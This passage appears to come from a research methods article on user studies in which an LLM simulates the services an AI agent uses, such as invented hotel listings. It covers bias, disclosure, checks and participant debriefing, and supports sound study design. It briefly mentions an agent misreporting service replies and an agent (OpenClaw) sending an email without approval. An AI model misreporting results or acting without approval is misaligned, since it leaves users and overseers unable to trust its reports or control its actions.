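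*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found similarly optimistic results in the board game Diplomacy. Agents' plans looked more successful when a language model simulated the game than when the real game software carried them out. Giving the agent more plans to choose from increased the gains the model predicted, but not the actual gains. The simulation mostly helped when the agent knew what the other players would do.

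Using a different model in the backend would remove some of these shared assumptions. In Chen and Chen's experiment, the smallest model chose correctly 5.0 points more often when a larger model wrote the descriptions, while the smallest model's descriptions made both larger models less accurate. But models from different companies learn from many of the same texts, so two of them may still make the same assumptions.

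If the model also judges the result, it may miss a mistake that it would have made itself, and it might rate text that resembles its own more highly. The evidence described so far doesn't settle how much this matters for service data. The judges in *EvalDetectBench* all rated Claude's replies the most natural, so they did not simply favour their own model family. In *Gecko*, the judge was slightly stricter with simulated tools. It recognised 91.3% of successful attempts, compared with 96.7% with real tools, and caught 87.5% of failures in both cases.

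The choice of judge matters less when simulated replies can be compared with real ones. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to score simulated replies against the real ones. Some judges were stricter than others, but they ranked the simulators almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. A judge of invented hotel listings has no real listings to compare them with. People can rate the sessions instead, but the agent still chooses which hotels they see. To test for self-preference in that choice, researchers could have two models describe the same forty hotels, with the same prices and locations, and count which model's descriptions the agent recommends more often.

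### What a shared database removes

An obvious solution to the problem in the two-city example is to use one city. If the hotels are frozen, or stored in a database that ordinary code searches, they exist before anyone asks for them, so "cheap hotel" and the form's request select from the same hotels. The form may still get better results, but only because it searches better, which is part of what the study is meant to measure.

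Several systems limit what the generator can make up. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) specifies in advance what each action should return and restricts the language model to carrying out these specifications, partly to avoid bias from the simulation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* built 1,000 fictional worlds for its search agents, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows, and had the generator write search results that match the database. *Gecko* compared full and partial simulation on customer service tasks. With a GPT-5 mini agent, rehearsing in a fully simulated environment raised the success rate from 65.3% to 67.4%. When the agent could look up information in the real database and only the actions were simulated, the rate rose to 71.8%.

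A shared database leaves other biases in place.

| Bias | With a shared database | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The stock changes with the request | Gone | |
| Too many hotels suit the task | Remains, and the same for both designs at the start | Matching the share of suitable hotels to a real site |
| Too little variety, favourite names or districts | Remains | Counting them, then replacing some by hand |
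| Missing or false failures | Gone if code decides which calls fail | Copying failure rates from a live service |
| Agent and data share a model's assumptions | Remains if the same model wrote the data | Data from real listings, or at least from another model |
| Unusual requests find nothing | New | Pilot sessions to collect such requests |

The excess of suitable hotels can distort a comparison even though everyone gets the same data. Suppose one design shows three of the forty hotels at random, while another filters them by the participant's wishes. If eight hotels are suitable, the random three include at least one of them 50% of the time, and the filter always finds one. If the generator made 32 of the forty suitable, the random three include at least one 99% of the time. The filter's advantage shrinks from 50 percentage points to less than one, so researchers could wrongly conclude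 that filtering is useless because the generated data made it unnecessary.

The last row of the table gives researchers a reason to bring the generator back for requests that the database can't answer. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that keeps a fixed store of knowledge about an environment, drawn from recordings of real use, and a separate record of the current session. The simulator treats anything missing from the session record as unknown rather than absent, so it may still invent it. In a hotel study, this would restore the original bias for requests that the database can't answer. If people mention their dogs more often in a chat window than in a form with no field for dogs, the chat window's city will end up with more hotels that accept dogs. Researchers can avoid this by recording in advance which of the forty hotels take dogs,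 but they will only know to do so if someone asks about dogs in the pilot sessions.

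## How the choice is reported and checked

A generator can produce data that favours one design without anyone noticing during the sessions. Readers can only judge whether this happened if the researchers report which model wrote the data, what its prompt contained and whether all participants saw the same hotels. The user studies described earlier rarely include all three details in the paper itself.

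### What the papers disclose

| Study | How the paper describes the backend | Source of the data | What participants were told or could see | Limits discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuetUI, Xu and colleagues | Services "simulated via LLMs", in a parenthesis | A language model; supplementary files may say which | The paper doesn't say | Yes, including lost trust |
| Jelly, Cao and colleagues | Mainly generated data, with a reason | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o; supplementary files may say which | The paper doesn't say | Yes, with real data as the next step |
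| Coded tools, He and colleagues | A "simulation environment", in the abstract | Tools programmed in advance | Invented accounts and sums of money | Real environments may give other results |
| Scripted agent, Zhou and colleagues | A fixed series of images | Screens prepared in advance, with errors copied from real agents | The words "Agent is working" during waits | How realistic the assumed times and error rates are |
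| Real agent, Pochampally and colleagues | Invented files and a test email account | Documents made up for the study | That the email went to a test account | Tasks differ in several ways |
| Simulated correspondents, Long and colleagues | Simulated speakers | GPT-4o, from the researchers' descriptions | That the speakers were simulated, at the latest when rating their realism | Learned rules may reflect the researchers' assumptions |

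Anyone who reads only the DuetUI paper's abstract and worked example would assume that participants saw real search results. The abstract doesn't mention simulated services, and in the example the system searches the web for flights and hotels, after which the user books a room in Barcelona. The paper discloses the simulation later, in a parenthesis in the description of the software. The discussion is more open about it, but there Xu and colleagues call the data "high-fidelity" and cite Jelly, whose developers hadn't tested whether its values were true.

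Xu and colleagues also list the language models they used and the purpose of each, such as judging outputs or creating datasets, but the list omits the simulated services. DuetUI calls models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so one of these probably generated the service data. If the same model also ran the agent, the same assumptions could have shaped both the data and the agent's behavior.

Cao and colleagues are clearer. They say where the data came from and why, and present the opening dinner party story as imagined. GPT-4o wrote the data models, but the paper doesn't say which of the two language models filled in the values. The researchers published the participants' requests and put the 50 data models from their technical test on a public website. Anyone can send the same requests to the same model, but it will probably generate different hotels. Neither paper mentions releasing the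 values that participants actually saw, though the supplementary files might contain them.

A reader can work out every reply a coded mock gives from its program and database, but can't do the same from a generated backend's prompt, and so needs the replies as well.

Supplementary files don't always settle such questions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) cites a check of 85 conference papers from 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied files for repeating the work. Only five of those sets were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

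### What existing guidance asks for

The guidelines by Baltes and 21 colleagues separate requirements from recommendations and sort the uses of language models into seven types: labelling data, judging outputs, synthesising material, simulating participants, studying how engineers use models, building new tools on models, and benchmarking. Simulating a service doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. Synthesis is the closest, because it includes creating artificial data for an evaluation.

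The general rules still cover much of what a reader needs to know about a generated backend. Researchers must state the model, its version, the settings they chose and the date of the study in the paper itself. They must publish all prompts, show examples in the paper, and explain how code assembles any prompts during the session. They must report response times whenever these could affect participants' behaviour. The guidelines also recommend declaring each role separately when models have several, and publishing every tool call with its details, result and place in the sequence.

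Under these guidelines, the DuetUI paper should have listed the simulated services as a separate use of the language model, with the model's version and settings. DuetUI is not a software engineering study, so this comparison does not imply misconduct. Jelly appeared before the guidelines.

In their advice to reviewers, Baltes and colleagues accept that researchers may study a closed product whose workings they can't reveal, but insist that they fully disclose their own instruments and experimental materials. In a hotel study with a simulated backend, the agent may be a closed commercial product, but the invented hotel data are experimental material, so the researchers can't cite the company's secrecy as a reason to withhold them.

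Baltes and colleagues summarise separate guidelines for human-computer interaction by Navarro and colleagues. These give more weight to authors' time and page limits, and recommend that researchers disclose a prompt if it is central to their claims. The generator's prompt is central to the claim that a system gives helpful information, but hardly matters to the claim that menus save typing. The guidelines also recommend a modest test of the language model on typical inputs.

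Researchers may not know in advance which prompts will be central. DuetUI simulated services to keep attention on the interaction, but participants then complained about false information. Publishing the prompt takes one extra file, so for simulated services it is safer to always publish it.

Checklists for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, help with some points. HOW2BENCH is a 55-item checklist for coding benchmarks. Its makers surveyed 572 such benchmarks and found that 64% reported a single run without controlling for randomness. Bean and colleagues wrote a more general checklist, under which researchers should separate the ability they want to measure from other abilities the task requires, and sort failures by cause. In a hotel study, that would mean separating the agent's mistakes from the generator's. As Baltes and colleagues describe them, neither the checklists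 nor the guidelines by Navarro and colleagues specifically cover service data that a model writes for a user study.

### Checks, from cheap to expensive

Releasing the generated data takes a few hours and lets others look for differences between the groups. If 24 participants make 15 requests each, there are 360 replies, which one person could read in a day. The file should contain each request, the raw reply, the time, and the design the participant was using. A reader could then check whether people using the form were offered more suitable hotels than people using the chat window. The invented hotels raise no privacy problem, but participants' requests may mention an illness or a home address, so the researchers need to remove such details before release.

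Trust ratings may partly measure suspicion of the data. Researchers can check for this by asking participants whether the data seemed real, which adds about two minutes to each session. They should ask after the trust questionnaire, because the question can arouse suspicion, and begin with an open question ("Did anything seem wrong?") before mentioning invented hotels. Even if none of 24 participants noticed anything, as many as 14% of people in the wider population might.

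It is safer to keep all participants in the analysis and report how many in each group were suspicious. Excluding those who noticed that the data was simulated can bias the comparison, because people become suspicious only after they start using one of the designs. For example, if the cards show more details than the chat window, participants who use the cards have more chances to spot a false detail. Excluding those who did would leave the less attentive people in the cards group.

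Logging backend errors separately from agent errors takes perhaps a day of programming, which has to be done before the first session. For each request, the software saves what the agent asked for, what the service returned and what the screen showed. Someone who doesn't know which design was in use can then decide where each error arose. The DuetUI paper reports that its system failed to produce valid output five times, but doesn't report whether the simulated services caused any of these failures.

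Local experts can judge whether the listings are believable, which matters if participants know the city. Rating forty frozen hotel listings would take two or three people an afternoon. In the procedure Baltes and colleagues describe for this kind of rating, the experts judge a first batch together and write down their rules. They then rate further batches separately, measure how well they agree, and discuss the disagreements. The usual target is a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

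The experts could agree closely and still be wrong, since all three may have outdated ideas about what a room costs. They could rate each listing twice, first from memory and then after searching the web. The first rating estimates what participants would notice and the second whether the listing is true. The listings should be in plain text, because Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as language models.

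Using a second generator tests whether the result depends on which model generated the data. This need not require more participants, because half the people in each design can use a second set of hotels written by another company's model. Baltes and colleagues recommend including a model whose weights are public, because other researchers can still run it years later. They concede that this may be impractical if participants would have to do their tasks with two models, but here each person sees only one set.

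With 24 people, this gives only six for each combination of design and hotel set. The difference between the designs would have a margin of error of about 0.85 standard deviations. The margin of error for the change in that difference between hotel sets would be twice as large, about 1.7, so the check would reveal only a very large dependence on the generator. Researchers can supplement it with automated sessions, which need no participants, by running the same few hundred requests through both models and comparing prices, districts and the number of suitable hotels. These sessions can't show how people would react.

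A small live subset is the most expensive of these checks, but the only one that tests the designs with a real service. Eight more people could use both designs with real search results and booking switched off. If the designs were equally good, seven or more of the eight would prefer the same one about 7% of the time, so a group this small can confirm only a strong preference. The live subset may be more useful for finding problems the simulation left out, such as missing photos or searches without results. Comparing generated replies with recorded ones is cheaper, but doesn't show whether people still prefer the same design.

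Researchers who can afford only some of these checks should choose them based on the claim they want to support. A study of whether people can find the price filter needs little more than the released data and separate logs. In a study that measures trust, researchers should also ask participants about the data and include some live sessions.

### Telling participants

DuetUI's participants had a ten-minute introduction with a briefing on the study's goals and a short tutorial. Jelly's participants had a brief introduction before their practice task. Both groups gave written consent, but neither paper says whether anyone told them the data were invented.

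False data can do harm after the session. DuetUI's participants could choose tasks such as moving house, adopting a pet, and making a fitness plan with a diet. One of Jelly's participants, who was planning for the start of graduate school, got a list of school resources and contacts. A wrong phone number wastes a few minutes, but invented dietary advice could make someone ill. People who choose a task because it matters to them are also the most likely to use the results, so researchers who make a study more realistic in this way have more reason to warn participants about false data.

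Warning participants that the data is invented may change the trust that the researchers want to measure. Someone who knows the hotels are made up has no reason to blame the agent when one turns out not to exist. Their trust rating may then be higher, but it is a weaker measure of how they judge the agent's accuracy. The warning could also make participants suspicious of everything on the screen, much as people in Li and Aral's study trusted search answers less when they were labelled as AI-generated.

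The same warning may not affect both groups equally. In the DuetUI study, a warning about invented service data would have applied to DuetUI but not to Stitch, which supplied no such data. The problem is smaller when both designs show the same hotels.

Research ethics allows researchers to withhold some information until the end of a session if they meet certain conditions. The Belmont Report (1979), a statement of principles that underlies US rules on research with people, sets three. The study must really need the incomplete disclosure, participants must face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal, and there must be a plan, where appropriate, to debrief participants by explaining what was withheld and why. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association also requires psychologists to show that a study without deception isn't feasible. They must explain any deception as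 early as they can, preferably when the person finishes taking part, and let participants withdraw their data.

Telling participants beforehand that the backend is simulated lets them decide whether to take part on those terms, and protects them even if they leave early. This should be the default when participants bring their own plans, or when the study measures speed or ease of use, which a warning is unlikely to change much. Participants' reactions can still be informative after a warning. For example, OpenClaw's users objected to the unapproved email although they knew it went to a test account.

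Debriefing alone is easier to defend when everyone plans the same fictitious trip and trust is the main measure. The debriefing should take place before participants leave and should identify the invented items, because participants told only that "some data were simulated" won't know which phone number to ignore. In an online study, researchers also have to debrief people who drop out halfway. They can ask participants not to discuss the study until it is over, so that later participants don't know about the simulation in advance.

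As a compromise, researchers can tell all participants beforehand that the hotel information may be invented and that they shouldn't rely on it outside the session, then explain fully at the end. This protects participants without drawing attention to particular hotels. It may still raise or lower their trust somewhat, so the paper should quote the warning's exact wording.

### A model methods paragraph

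For the hotel study that compares a chat window with a page of cards, the description could read as follows. All the details are made up.

> Both designs used the same simulated hotel service and contacted no real one. On 3 March 2026, Model A (version 2.1) and Model B (version 4, open weights) each generated listings for forty Barcelona hotels from the same prompt, at temperature 1 and otherwise default settings. The agent ran on Model C. Two residents of Barcelona read all eighty listings, and we replaced seven that they found implausible before freezing both sets. Ordinary code searched the hotels, removed booked rooms and restored them before each session. Every answer appeared six seconds after the participant's request. In each design, six participants used Model A's hotels and six used Model B's. We told everyone beforehand that the hotel information might be invented and that they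 should not rely on it. After the trust questionnaire, we asked whether anything had seemed wrong or made up. Three people with the chat window and two with the cards said yes. We then explained that all the hotels were fictitious and offered to delete participants' data, but nobody asked us to. Over 352 requests, there were 14 cases where the service ignored a condition it did not recognise (chat 11, cards 3) and 9 where the agent misreported a reply (chat 5, cards 4). Eight other people tried both designs with live search results and no booking, and six of them preferred the cards. Our results concern how people compare hotels on the two screens, not how far they would trust the agent with real prices or their own money. The supplementary files contain the prompts, both sets of hotels, the code and the anonymised logs.
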